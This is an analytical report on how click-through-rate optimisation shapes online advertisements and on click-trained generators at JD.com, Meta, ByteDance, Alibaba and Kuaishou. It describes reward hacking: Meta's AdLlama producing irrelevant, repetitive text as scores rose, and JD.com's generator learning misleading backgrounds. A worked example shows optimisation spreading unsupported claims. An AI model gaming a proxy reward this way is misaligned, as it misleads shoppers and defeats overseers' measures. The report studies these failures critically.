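# Advertising optimised for clicks: attention-grabbing design, harm to users and proposed safeguards

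## How click prediction shapes advertisements

Large online platforms use software to sell advertising space each time a page loads. The software gathers the advertisements that could fill a slot, estimates how likely the user is to click on each, and holds an auction among them. The estimate helps decide which advertisements people see. Over the past two decades it has also influenced what advertisements look like, because advertisers and platforms pick, edit and now generate designs that score well on it. Critics fear that optimising for clicks will increasingly favour designs that annoy, over-stimulate, mislead or manipulate people.

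### Why platforms count clicks

An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person. The creative is the image, text or video that the person sees, and a conversion is whatever the advertiser wants to happen after the click, such as a purchase. Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions. Google's help page for advertisers, *Clickthrough rate (CTR)*, gives the example of five clicks on a hundred impressions, which is a CTR of 5%. Rates vary widely by setting. PPC Land's trade-press guide, *explaining click through rate*, puts the 2026 average at 6.64% on Google Ads and 0.68% for advertisements in ChatGPT.

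Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, and both numbers depend on counting conventions. Industry guidelines from 2009 distinguish four moments at which a click can count, from the user's tap to the loading of the advertiser's page, and each gives a lower total than the one before. In October 2017, Google Ad Manager began counting an impression only once the ad's content had downloaded, and reported CTRs rose without any change in behaviour.

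Clicks are useful to advertising platforms mainly because they are far more common than purchases, which makes differences between designs easier to detect. If 1% of the people who see an advertisement click on it and 2% of those who click buy something, 100,000 impressions yield about 1,000 clicks and 20 purchases. A rival design that draws 10% more of each would get 1,100 clicks and 22 purchases from the same number of impressions. The difference of 100 clicks is about twice the size of ordinary chance variation, but the difference of two purchases is too small to distinguish from chance.

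Purchases also arrive later than clicks. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026) explain in *MTL-MHOL* that someone who clicked yesterday without buying may never buy or may buy next week, so a platform must either train its models on old data or count slow buyers as non-buyers. Their remedy included training a purchase-prediction model to predict clicks as well, because clicks are more plentiful than purchases. On data from the advertising company Criteo, this added little. They scored models by the percentage reduction in prediction error compared with always guessing the average. Better handling of the delay raised the score from 28.9 to 36.3, and adding click prediction raised it to 36.7, a gain smaller than the usual variation between test periods.

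Platforms also use clicks because that data is easier to obtain. In *Learning to Create Better Ads*, Mishra, Verma and colleagues (2020) used only click data from Yahoo because the platform usually owns that data but not the sales records. Many advertisers never share their conversions, and Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018) point out in *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* that those who do are a biased sample.

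### The auction

Google sold AdWords advertisements by the thousand impressions until February 2002, when it introduced charging by the click and began ranking advertisers by their bid weighted by click-through rate (CTR). *The Market Design for Formulary Positions* (2025), a paper on drug purchasing that borrows from Google's auction, explains the commercial reason for this weighting. A platform paid by the click earns the bid multiplied by the click rate, so ranking on bids alone could give the top positions to high bidders whose advertisements hardly anyone clicks.

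The usual ranking score is the effective cost per mille (eCPM), the revenue a platform can expect from a thousand impressions. Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, writes it as

eCPM = bid per click × predicted CTR × 1,000.

If an advertiser bids $1.00 per click and has a predicted click-through rate (CTR) of 1%, a thousand impressions are worth $1.00 × 0.01 × 1,000 = $10 to the platform. If a second advertiser bids only $0.60 but has a predicted CTR of 2%, the same impressions are worth $12, so the lower bidder wins. Under a generalised second-price auction, in which the winner pays just enough to keep its place, it would pay about $0.50 per click, the price at which a thousand impressions are worth the same $10 as the first advertiser's bid.

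The losing advertiser can overtake the winner by bidding more than $1.20 and paying more for each click, or by keeping its bid and finding a design that lifts its predicted CTR above 1.2%. A 20% increase in predicted CTR raises an ad's ranking score as much as a 20% higher bid.

*Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (Kaplan and Shtoff, 2023) describes a real system that handled more than two billion impressions a day and ranked pay-per-click advertisements by bid times predicted click-through rate. Its model represented each user and each advertisement as a list of numbers. It multiplied the two lists entry by entry, added the products and a constant, and converted the total into the probability of a click. In training, every click counted as a 1 and every impression without a click as a 0.

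Some auctions score advertisements on more than predicted clicks. When advertisers bid for conversions, such as purchases, the score also includes the predicted share of clickers who will convert, as Chen explains. A design that attracts many clicks from people who never buy then loses much of its advantage, to the extent that the platform can predict sales. Google's search auction also considers relevance and the quality of the page the advertisement links to, among other factors listed in Google's *About Ad Rank*.

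### From ranking advertisements to making them

At first, prediction affected design only through selection. An advertiser wrote several finished advertisements, the platform showed them to comparable people, and the advertiser dropped the weak ones. The Yahoo system that Mishra and colleagues studied did this with A/B tests, choosing at random among a group of advertisements with the same target audience, so that any difference in click-through rate came from the text or the image. People still did all the designing, and they had to keep making new advertisements because audiences tire of ones they have seen too often.

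Platforms then began to assemble advertisements from parts. An advertiser supplies a product photograph and some text, and software combines them with templates, fonts, colours and sizes. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2021), working with the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, calculate in *Efficient Optimal Selection for Composited Advertising Creatives with Tree Structure* that 5 templates, 10 fonts, 20 text colours and 20 picture sizes give 20,000 candidates for one product. The typical product on the platform they examined received fewer than ten impressions a day, so showing each candidate once would take more than five years. Their method therefore estimates how much each element, and each pairing of certain elements, adds to the chance of a click, and searches for the combination with the highest predicted total. A designer can rule out particular pairings, such as pale text on a pale background,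 but the method otherwise optimises only for clicks.

The industry calls this approach dynamic creative optimisation when the system also matches variants to viewers. *PinDCO* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Pinterest runs on its image-sharing platform. For each advertisement that might fill a slot, the system looks up the available variants and discards the least promising with a small model that needs little computing power. A larger network, with separate parts for components such as image, title and layout, then predicts how much each remaining variant would raise or lower the advertisement's expected CTR for this user. The system usually shows the variant with the highest score. In a small share of cases it shows another variant at random, to keep collecting evidence about designs it would otherwise not show.

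One side effect of this process on Pinterest is that taller variants of an advertisement can win clicks by taking attention from their neighbours. Pinterest arranges pictures in columns of fixed width and variable height, so a taller advertisement takes up more of the screen and pushes whatever is beneath it further down. PinDCO counters this advantage by multiplying each variant's score by a penalty, 1 − tanh(*k*(*r* − 1)), kept between 0 and 1, where *r* is the variant's height-to-width ratio relative to the original's and *k* sets the severity.

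In live tests, PinDCO raised advertising CTR by 3.09% compared with Pinterest's earlier practice of choosing variants by one simple rule. It also raised "successful sessions" by 0.04%; these are visits in which the user clicked, saved or reacted to something, paid or unpaid. Two simpler systems without the penalty raised CTR by 1.49% and 1.70% but lowered successful sessions by 0.24% and 0.12%. Under those two systems, users clicked on more advertisements, but their visits were slightly worse overall by Pinterest's own measure.

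The penalty's share of the improvement is harder to determine because PinDCO also has a stronger prediction model. Hao and colleagues report the penalty's separate effect only on CTR and shape. Among advertisements with several variants, CTR rose 9.8% without the penalty and 9.5% with it, while the average height-to-width ratio rose 7.21% without it and 5.22% with it. The penalty therefore limited the shift towards taller advertisements with very little loss in CTR, but the system still picked taller advertisements than Pinterest had shown before. Successful sessions are themselves a count of clicks and similar actions, so it remains unclear whether people liked the result.

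Most recently, software has begun to write or draw advertisements itself and learn from the clicks. In an early version, Mishra and colleagues gathered pairs of advertisements from the A/B tests of more than 3,500 advertisers. The advertisements in each pair came from the same advertiser and reached the same audience, but one had a click-through rate (CTR) at least 10% higher. The researchers then trained a model to turn the weaker text into the stronger. For example, "great offers on cowboy boots!" might become "limited time offer on new cowboy boots!". Phrases such as "limited time offer" were associated with higher CTR among retailers, and recommendations like these raised one major advertiser's CTR by 87%. The training data included the text, tags for the objects in the image, the advertiser's category and which advertisement had the higher CTR, but didn't include whether an offer really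 had an end date.

Large advertising platforms now routinely generate ad content. *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's text customisation feature refreshes its machine-written text at least every 48 hours and runs it only when a model predicts that it will perform better than the advertiser's own text.

A reward model is a model trained to score outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its use in chatbot training, where it learns from people's choices between answers. For an advertising generator, the score can be the number of clicks that a headline or image is likely to get. Preference optimisation trains a generator on pairs of outputs, making outputs like the preferred one more probable and outputs like the other less probable. In advertising, the preferred output is usually the one that drew more clicks.

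### What a click leaves out

A click is a proxy, an easily counted stand-in for the real goal, which here is a sale for the advertiser or something useful for the viewer. Proxies tend to become poor measures once they become targets. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) place this maxim, known as Goodhart's law, at the centre of their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They use the term reward hacking for cases in which training shifts a model toward outputs that score highly on the proxy but do worse on the real goal, which can happen without any intention to cheat.

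*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small calculation to show how a score that looks sound can go wrong. The calculation concerns three possible outputs of a language model, but they could equally be three headlines. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and each has an irrelevant feature that the score happens to reward, worth 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. If the score gives acceptability a weight of 60% and the irrelevant feature 40%, the totals are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable headline scores highest. Before training, the generator produces that headline only 2% of the time and each of the others 49% of the time, so anyone who checked its ordinary output would find that better headlines generally score higher. Training that simply maximised the score would still push the generator to the third headline, and average acceptability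 would fall from 0.74 to 0.40.

The danger of optimising advertisements for clicks depends on what makes people click besides usefulness. Google tells advertisers that a high click-through rate (CTR) is a good indication that people find an advertisement helpful and relevant. This must often be true, since somebody shopping for boots is more likely to click on an advertisement for boots. But a design can also raise CTR by using size, motion or contrast to attract more attention, without offering the viewer anything better. An advertisement can promise something that the page behind it does not deliver, or collect accidental clicks from people trying to scroll. PPC Land similarly says that provocative advertisements, misleading headlines and accidental taps raise CTR without producing revenue.

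A click log records every click as a 1, whatever the reason for it. The time people then spend on the advertiser's page before coming back gives some indication of the reason. Tolomei and colleagues sorted clicks at Yahoo by this time and found three overlapping groups: accidental clicks, with returns after roughly two seconds; short clicks, which they interpret as intentional but disappointing; and long clicks. In a sample of 40 advertisements, clicks that led to a conversion typically lasted about 308 seconds and the others about 26. Time on the page is still an imperfect guide, because a misleading advertisement can keep people there for minutes while they look for what it promised.

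Kaplan and Shtoff classified every click shorter than three seconds as accidental, which came to 4.17% of all clicks. They had a recorded time for only 13% of clicks and treated the rest as long, so the figure is a lower bound on clicks that brief. Their data also suggest that the creative is not to blame for all such clicks. Of two campaigns in the same position on the same site, one had a total CTR 45.5% higher than the other, but its rate of accidental clicks was only 6.1% higher. Device and familiarity with the site made more difference. Two campaigns are weak evidence, though, and both used a format that resembles the surrounding articles, which gives designers little room to provoke mistaken taps.

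### Annoying, over-stimulating, deceptive and manipulative design

Complaints about click-driven advertising often combine objections that need separate proof. Evidence of annoyance has to come from the people who see an advertisement, through ratings and complaints or through behaviour such as closing it, installing a blocker or leaving the site. A high click-through rate does not rule out annoyance, because the few people who click may be far outnumbered by those the advertisement annoys.

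Over-stimulating design captures attention through intensity, such as flashing, sound, rapid motion or clutter, regardless of the advertisement's message. Some of this can be measured in the advertisement itself, such as how fast it flashes. The rest has to be tested on viewers, by checking whether they read more slowly, remember less of the page or report strain. Over-stimulation is different from annoyance. A moving banner can break someone's concentration without annoying them, and a dull, silent advertisement that covers the whole screen can infuriate people without over-stimulating them.

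Showing that an advertisement is deceptive means comparing what it leads people to believe with the facts. This requires knowing both the product and the audience, because literally true wording can still give most readers a false impression. The interface can also be deceptive, as when a fake "close" button opens the advertiser's page. Interfaces that lead people to do things they did not intend, or would not choose if informed, are called dark patterns or deceptive design.

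Manipulation is the hardest of these charges to establish, because every word of a manipulative advertisement may be true. A countdown to a real deadline can rush people into choosing without thinking, and a gambling offer can reach someone just after a heavy loss. Ordinary persuasion also changes choices, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence of manipulation by itself. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing what people choose with and without the pressure, and by asking whether they stand by their choice after they have had time to reflect and have learned how the advertisement influenced them.

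## Systems that generate advertisements for clicks: JD.com and Meta

JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have both published detailed accounts of advertisement generators that learn from clicks. JD.com's systems make product pictures, while Meta's rewrites the text of advertisements. The systems also differ in how they use clicks in training and in what people check before an advertisement runs.

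### JD.com's generated backgrounds

*CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIG, a system that puts a new background behind a cut-out photograph of a product. A language model that can process images receives the photograph and writes a short description of a setting. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, then generates that setting while the software repeatedly restores the original product to its place, so that only the background changes.

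The researchers started with LLaVA, an openly available model, and first trained it on 1.2 million examples from online shops. The tasks included describing a product's background from a photograph, writing product titles, and writing or improving instructions for the image generator. This pre-training used no click data and taught the model what shop pictures usually look like. Advertising professionals judged 84.2% of the resulting backgrounds suitable for the product, compared with 75.3% for the original LLaVA.

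Next came the reward model, the part that learns what people click on. Click-through rates differ widely between products for reasons that have nothing to do with the picture, since people shop for water bottles and office chairs in different ways. The researchers therefore trained the model to compare two pictures of the same product. It receives them side by side, together with details such as the product's title and category, and gives the probability that each has the higher CTR. Training reduced a combination of two errors:

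L_reward = L_comparison + 0.5 × L_CTR

The first term is large when the model gives a low probability to the picture with the higher click rate. The second is the squared difference between predicted and actual click rates. Adding the second term raised accuracy only slightly, from 58.2% to 58.6%, on 1,528 test pairs.

Guessing which of two pictures had the higher click rate would score 50%, and general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to that. The task is hard partly because of the data. A picture needed only 50 impressions to enter the training set. If 3% of viewers click, that gives one or two clicks, so luck often decides which picture in a pair wins. Test pictures needed at least 1,000 impressions and a 5% difference in click rate, but at the same 3% that could mean 30 clicks against 32. Even a perfect judge would score well below 100% on such pairs. A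 generator can still learn from a weak judge, because small tendencies add up over many comparisons, but it also learns the judge's mistakes.

The last stage was preference optimisation, on about 32,000 products. In each of five rounds, the language model wrote two new background descriptions for every product, Stable Diffusion turned both into pictures, and the reward model picked the one more likely to draw clicks. The researchers then adjusted the language model to reduce the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss:

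L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here *x* is the product's photograph and details, *y*⁺ is the winning description and *y*⁻ is the losing one. π is the probability that the model in training would write a description, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy.

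At the start the two models agree, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the winning description and halves that of the losing one. With β set to 1, the quantity in the outer brackets becomes 1.39, σ turns it into 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. The formula takes into account which picture won, but not why it won or whether the setting gives a fair idea of the product.

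### Backgrounds that mislead shoppers

Chen and colleagues warn that training on reward alone can produce "disharmonious backgrounds that mislead users and lead to poor shopping experiences". In their example, a dynamic, sporty background raises the click-through rate of athletic shoes, and a generator that learns to produce such backgrounds may put them behind cosmetics too.

Their remedy adds a second set of training pairs. In these pairs the description stays the same and the product information changes:

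L_PCPO = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁺ | x̃) / π₀(y⁺ | x̃)] )

PCPO stands for product-centric preference optimisation, and *x̃* is a spoiled version of the product information. The researchers made it by either hiding 75% of the product photograph or swapping in text from another product. L_PCPO falls when the winning description becomes more probable given the original product information than given the spoiled version. The total training loss is the sum of L_DPO and L_PCPO.

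To test how well this worked, the team generated backgrounds for 1,000 products and asked experienced advertising professionals whether each suited its product. Over five rounds of training, the share judged suitable fell from 84.2% to 59.7% with DPO alone, but only to 79.8% with the added pairs. This is direct evidence that optimising for predicted clicks can make advertisements worse by a standard people care about, and that a fairly simple change can prevent most of the decline.

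The change ties each description to its product, which discourages the generator from using one popular background for everything. But *y*⁺ is still whichever description the reward model scored higher, so if a running track behind a lipstick scored higher, both terms would count the running track as correct for that lipstick.

The professionals also used a narrower standard than the word "mislead" suggests, and nobody asked shoppers what the pictures led them to believe. The guidelines listed mismatches of scale (a washing machine beside an oversized bottle of detergent), mismatches of scene (winter coats on a tropical beach) and harsh clashes of colour. A picture of a flimsy pan in a restaurant kitchen would pass all of these checks, even if the kitchen led shoppers to expect professional equipment.

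The team then ran the pictures for a week in 44 product categories, over more than ten million impressions. Compared with the same generator before click training, the full method raised CTR by 7.4% and DPO alone raised it by 5.7%. The gap was widest in beauty products, where the full method gained 9.5% and DPO alone gained 3.7%. DPO alone did better in digital products, gaining 5.8% compared with 3.2% for the full method.

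The test can't establish that suitable backgrounds usually win more clicks, as this would suggest, because advertising professionals made sure that only pictures with matching backgrounds ran. About 40% of the pictures produced by DPO alone had failed that standard in the earlier test. Shoppers never saw pictures of that kind, so it is unknown whether they would have drawn more clicks or fewer. If suitable backgrounds did usually win more clicks, the platform's interest would coincide with the shopper's.

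Chen and colleagues also describe a filter that removed inappropriate images. The pictures contained no portraits, and professionals screened them for bias, offensive content and legal compliance. The company also labels the images as AI-generated. A legal check could in principle catch false advertising, though the risks the researchers name are discrimination and the use of people's likenesses.

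### Editing advertisements feature by feature

CAIG learns from whole pictures, so when one loses to another, training discourages everything in its description, including features that may have attracted clicks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, give this as a reason for building ECC, a different JD.com system that edits existing advertisements and tries to change only the features that limit their clicks.

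The researchers first needed a list of features to change. A vision model labelled more than 550,000 live advertising images on 51 attributes, such as the number of text blocks, the colour tone of the background and whether a person appears. They dropped 14 attributes because the labels were unreliable, redundant or too rarely varied. They tested the other 37 against each image's CTR relative to other images of the same product, and kept 28.

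One of the tests was an analysis of variance. It sorts the images into groups by the value of an attribute and divides the variation in CTR between the groups by the variation within them. If the ratio is large, the attribute probably has some association with clicks. The other was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that predicts CTR from all the attributes together and shows how much each contributes to the prediction. The largest contributions came from:

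| Attribute | Share of the random forest's prediction |
|---|---|
| Font style and effects | 9.45% |
| Background colour tone | 8.29% |
| Number of text blocks | 6.28% |
| Visual style | 6.08% |
| Shooting angle | 6.04% |
| Number of products shown | 5.94% |

The presence of a human model contributed only 0.14%. This ranking is rough because random forests tend to favour attributes with many possible values, and several of the top attributes have open-ended lists of values while the presence of a human model has only two. With half a million images, even tiny differences in CTR can also be statistically significant.

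Neither test shows which design choices raise CTR. The analysis shows that the choice of font effect matters, for example, but not which option, such as glow, neon, metallic texture or no effect, gets the most clicks. The same is true of the number of text blocks and of element density, which runs from sparse to dense. Average CTRs for the different values of these attributes would show whether clicks favour louder design, but Zhang and colleagues do not publish them.

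Zhang and colleagues describe the edited images in their published examples as having cleaner layouts, clearer presentation of the product and more focused text. This is evidence against the prediction that optimising for clicks always leads to more clutter and noise, but it is modest because the researchers chose the examples. They did not report the overall change in density, which they could have measured by running their own labelling model on every image before and after editing.

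ECC's training began with pairs of images of the same product that had clearly different click rates. GPT-5.5 compared the images in each pair and suggested improvements to the weaker one, guided by the 28 attributes. The team used about 102,000 such examples to train a smaller model to suggest edits by itself. This model then proposed several sets of edits for each advertisement, image-editing software made them, and the results ran live. The team used real clicks at this stage because earlier reward models had been right only about 58% of the time. The live tests produced 68,704 pairs of better and worse suggestions.

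A model trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO learned the order of the sentences in a suggestion about as much as the value of the edits. A suggestion might be to simplify the background, enlarge the product and shorten the text, and the order of these steps makes no difference to the finished image. Yet the model preferred a winning suggestion over the same suggestion with its sentences reordered by 0.0210 on the researchers' scale, almost as much as it preferred the winner over the loser (0.0213).

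Zhang and colleagues corrected this with a penalty:

L_CPO = L_DPO + λ ( log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log π(ỹ⁺ | x) / |ỹ⁺| )²

Here *ỹ*⁺ is the winning suggestion with its steps in another order, |*y*| is the length of a suggestion, and λ, which the team set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The added term is zero when the model assigns both orders the same probability after adjusting for length. With this term, the preference for the winning suggestion over its reordered copy fell to 0.0119, and the preference for it over the losing suggestion rose to 0.0316.

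### What produced ECC's gain

In a week-long test with about 20 million impressions, ECC's edits raised CTR by 6.86% over the original advertisements, while CAIG's raised it by 0.20%. CAIG's gain was 7.4% in its own trial, but that trial compared it with an earlier version of itself rather than with advertisements already in use. The ECC team also used Google's Gemini image editor to apply every method's suggestions to finished advertisements, a use CAIG was not built for.

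Suggestions from Gemini raised CTR by 5.52% and suggestions from GPT by 3.25%, although neither general-purpose model had JD.com's click training. Ordinary DPO on the company's click data raised it by only 0.68%. Most of the improvement seems to come from competent redesign, since JD.com's click-trained model beat Gemini by 1.34 percentage points. The researchers give no margin of error for any of these figures. The cleaner look of the edited images may also come more from the editing software's built-in style than from shoppers' clicks.

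The gains ranged from 3.28% for personal care products to 14.01% for home appliances. Four automated systems for rating image quality also ranked ECC's pictures above the originals on average, but their rankings differed from one another and didn't fully match the click results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attractive images and effective advertisements are different things.

ECC needs more checking for honesty than CAIG did, because it can change the words on an advertisement as well as the background. Professional practitioners reviewed all the edited images before the live test for visual quality and for how well the product matched the background. Zhang and colleagues describe no check of whether the new wording was true or whether the edited picture still showed the product accurately. They say the edits preserve the product's identity and core content, but they don't report measuring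 this.

The researchers dropped the content of the text as an attribute because platform review, legal requirements and business rules often constrain it. This suggests that the platform has some control over what advertisements may claim, though the researchers don't say whether the edited versions went through these checks. They also dropped the appropriateness of the text because it was too subjective to label automatically at scale. An advertisement's claims are harder to label than its colours, so a method that relies on automatic labels tends to leave them out.

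### Meta's AdLlama

Meta's system uses a language model to suggest alternative versions of the text an advertiser types when creating a Facebook advertisement. Meta released the first such model in November 2023, after training it to imitate rewrites made under instructions such as "make clear" and "pose as a question". *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which learned from clicks.

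The click data came from an older Meta tool that let advertisers test several of their own texts in one advertisement. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so the text was the likeliest cause of a difference in CTR. Jiang and colleagues kept texts with at least 2,000 impressions and formed about seven million pairs. They trained a reward model *r* under the assumption that the chance of one text beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

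P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. The model correctly predicted the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not been trained on, an accuracy similar to that of JD.com's model.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning: the language model wrote texts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring texts more probable. ECC learned from a fixed set of winners and losers. AdLlama, like CAIG, kept producing new text during training, so it could discover whatever the reward model happened to like. Training maximised the average of

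r(x, y) − β KL(π, π₀) − α length(y)

The first part is the predicted appeal of text *y*, written in response to the advertiser's original *x*. The second, the drift penalty, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The third penalises long texts, because without it the model tended to write too much. Suppose one text scores 2.0 with 40 tokens, or word fragments, and another scores 2.3 with 80. If α is 0.01, the length penalty reduces the scores to 1.6 and 1.5, so the shorter text now scores higher.

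It may seem that the drift penalty would also keep the model honest, but it only makes unusual behaviour expensive. If reward and drift are the only considerations, the best possible model produces each text with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

If, for example, the starting model adds an unsupported claim to 2% of its texts and the claim raises the score by one point, the optimised model makes the claim in about 5% of its texts when β is 1 and about 53% when β is 0.25. The penalty slows the shift, but it applies in the same way to false claims and clearer sentences. Jiang and colleagues don't publish the values they used.

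They ran into reward hacking. After a certain amount of training, the reward scores kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. They saved versions of the model during training and chose one from before the decline, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human preference judgements. This works well for faults that readers can see, but a fluent sentence that overstates a discount would be harder to catch, because a reader would need to know the actual offer. Companies differ on whether to take the risk. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou decided against reinforcement learning for its own generator.

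### The Facebook experiment

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States one of two AI models that suggest advertising text, AdLlama or the latest imitation model. The comparison covered all the advertisements they created in those ten weeks to prompt an immediate response, whether or not they used the suggestions.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% without it). The standard error implies that the increase was between roughly 0.7% and 13%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is quite uncertain. Without statistical adjustment, total clicks divided by total impressions gave rates of 3.04% without AdLlama and 3.44% with it. Clicks per advertiser rose while impressions showed no clear change, which is consistent with a higher click-through rate.

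AdLlama's users also created more versions of each advertisement. The average number of versions per advertiser rose from 16.8 to 19.9, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The extra versions may also have caused part of the rise in CTR, because Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best and had more to choose from. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of better sentences.

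AdLlama's text could run only after the advertiser selected it. Advertisers could pick up to five versions in total, edit them, write their own or ignore the suggestions. This protects against false claims better than JD.com's review of picture quality, because the advertiser knows the product and can recognise an invented guarantee. But advertisers also want clicks and may accept a flattering exaggeration. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often advertisers rejected or corrected a text because it was wrong. They also didn't use advertisers' choices in training, although they suggest doing so in future. A banner system from the Japanese agency Hakuhodo does learn from a designer's choices.

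The appendix contains many statistical checks on CTR, but no measure of accuracy, complaints or regret among the people who clicked. The researchers also report there that the machine-written examples used to train the imitation models had higher rates of hallucination (invented content) than the human-written ones. Meta mixed the two sources to balance creativity and quality, and built AdLlama on the result. The researchers therefore knew that invented content was a problem in this kind of text, but they give no rate of it for AdLlama, before or after click training.

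They also acknowledge that CTR is a proxy for the real goal, purchases or other conversions, which were too rare and noisy to train on. They still describe the gain as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That would follow if the additional clicks led to sales as often as the earlier ones, but they present no conversion data to show this.

### What Meta has automated since

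AdLlama produced alternatives to a message that a person had written, but Meta's newer tools automate more of the process. With Advantage+, Meta's collection of automated settings, an advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some materials (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). The system decides who sees which version, where and at what price. When Meta announced Advantage+ shopping campaigns in August 2022, it promised automatic testing of up to 150 combinations of creative elements and cited a 12% lower cost per purchase across 15 A/B tests. Unlike the AdLlama result, that figure concerns sales, but it reflects the whole package of automation and so provides little evidence about the effect of the creative elements alone.

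In June 2026 Meta began offering selected advertisers a tool that identifies which advertisements perform well, generates new ones from them and tests the results. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*, quotes Meta describing this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next". Unlike AdLlama, which learned once from a fixed archive of human-written text, the new tool uses the results of each campaign in the next round of designs, although it is unclear from Meta's description whether those results also retrain the generator. At the same time, Meta extended text generation to words inside the image, drawing on past performance, as PPC Land reports. Meta plans for advertisers to provide only context and guidance, according to Hale (2026) in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*.

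In July 2026 Meta said that it would soon add its image generator, Muse Image, to Advantage+, according to MediaPost's *Meta Adding 'Reasoning' Image-Generator To Ad Suite* (2026). By October its Ads Creative Studio could produce different versions of a video by changing the audio, length, captions or closing scene, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* that Meta was also testing new ways to show advertisers which creative features work.

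These changes make the advertiser's approval a weaker check, though they don't necessarily end the right to approve what runs. An advertiser can read five short texts in a minute, but checking dozens of combinations of image, caption and video for a misleading impression takes much longer, and an advertiser who chose automation to save time has little reason to do it.

### What the teams measured

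ByteDance and Alibaba went somewhat further in measuring what happened after the click. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of video advertisements that ByteDance tested on TikTok. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes CTOP, which writes product titles for Alibaba's shopping platforms. The table can't be used to rank the systems, because their headline figures come from different comparisons.

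| System | Change in CTR | Compared with | Result beyond clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIG (JD.com) | +7.4% | The same generator before click training | None reported |
| ECC (JD.com) | +6.86% | The original advertisements | A revenue forecast |
| AdLlama (Meta) | +6.7% | A model trained to imitate good advertisements | None reported for viewers or sales |
| AgenticGen (ByteDance) | +2.72% | The same system before training on feedback | Conversions per click up 2.63% |
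| CTOP (Alibaba) | +1.11% | Human-written titles | Revenue per thousand impressions up 1.02% |

The AgenticGen result is the best evidence here against the fear that optimising for clicks attracts people who then find nothing they want. If the additional clicks had come from such people, the share of clicks leading to a conversion should have fallen, but it rose. Alibaba's revenue figure is less informative, because where advertisers pay by the click, more clicks bring the platform more money whether or not anyone buys. Alibaba's titles are another example of training on clicks producing less cluttered text. The researchers describe the human-written titles as stuffed with keywords and the more successful generated ones as concise, again based on selected examples.

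ByteDance's system was trained for quality as well as clicks. Bu and colleagues observed that a video can perform well while containing visual glitches or clickbait, so they added a second reward model to judge quality. Three people compared each pair of videos, and the team trained this model only on pairs where all three agreed. The model matched human judgements 69.5% of the time but picked the video with the higher CTR only 53.3% of the time, so the quality people perceived was only loosely connected to clicks.

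The researchers also tried each reward separately and compared the resulting videos with those the system made before this training. With the click-based reward alone, the new videos won 61.0% of comparisons on predicted performance and 51.7% on quality. With a weighted mixture of the two rewards, they won 60.5% on predicted performance and 55.9% on quality. Compared with the click-based reward alone, the mixture therefore raised the quality win rate by 4.2 percentage points and lowered the performance win rate by 0.5. The reward models themselves scored these comparisons, so the results may overstate the method's benefits.

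The quality standard is broader than JD.com's check of backgrounds. It includes logical coherence and consistency with the product, and it rewards videos that grab attention strongly, but it doesn't test honesty. None of the five teams reports checking a sample of advertisements against product facts before and after click training, which would show directly whether the training made the advertisements less truthful.

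## False claims learned from audience feedback: Kuaishou and a Stanford simulation

Engineers at the video platform Kuaishou report that training a system on clicks can make its text less factual. Their system writes notifications that invite people to open the app and watch a video. Notifications aren't paid advertisements, but Kuaishou similarly uses clicks to choose their wording. The engineers don't say how many false statements they found, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was. Two researchers at Stanford University counted a model's false statements in a simulated market before and after training it on the choices of artificial shoppers.

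### How Kuaishou chooses its notifications

Kuaishou's staff can write only a few thousand notifications a day, far too few for the number of videos people upload. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that automates the work. One model turns a video's frames, speech and title into a written description. A fairly small language model then uses the description to write several notifications in different styles, such as suspenseful, emotional or practical.

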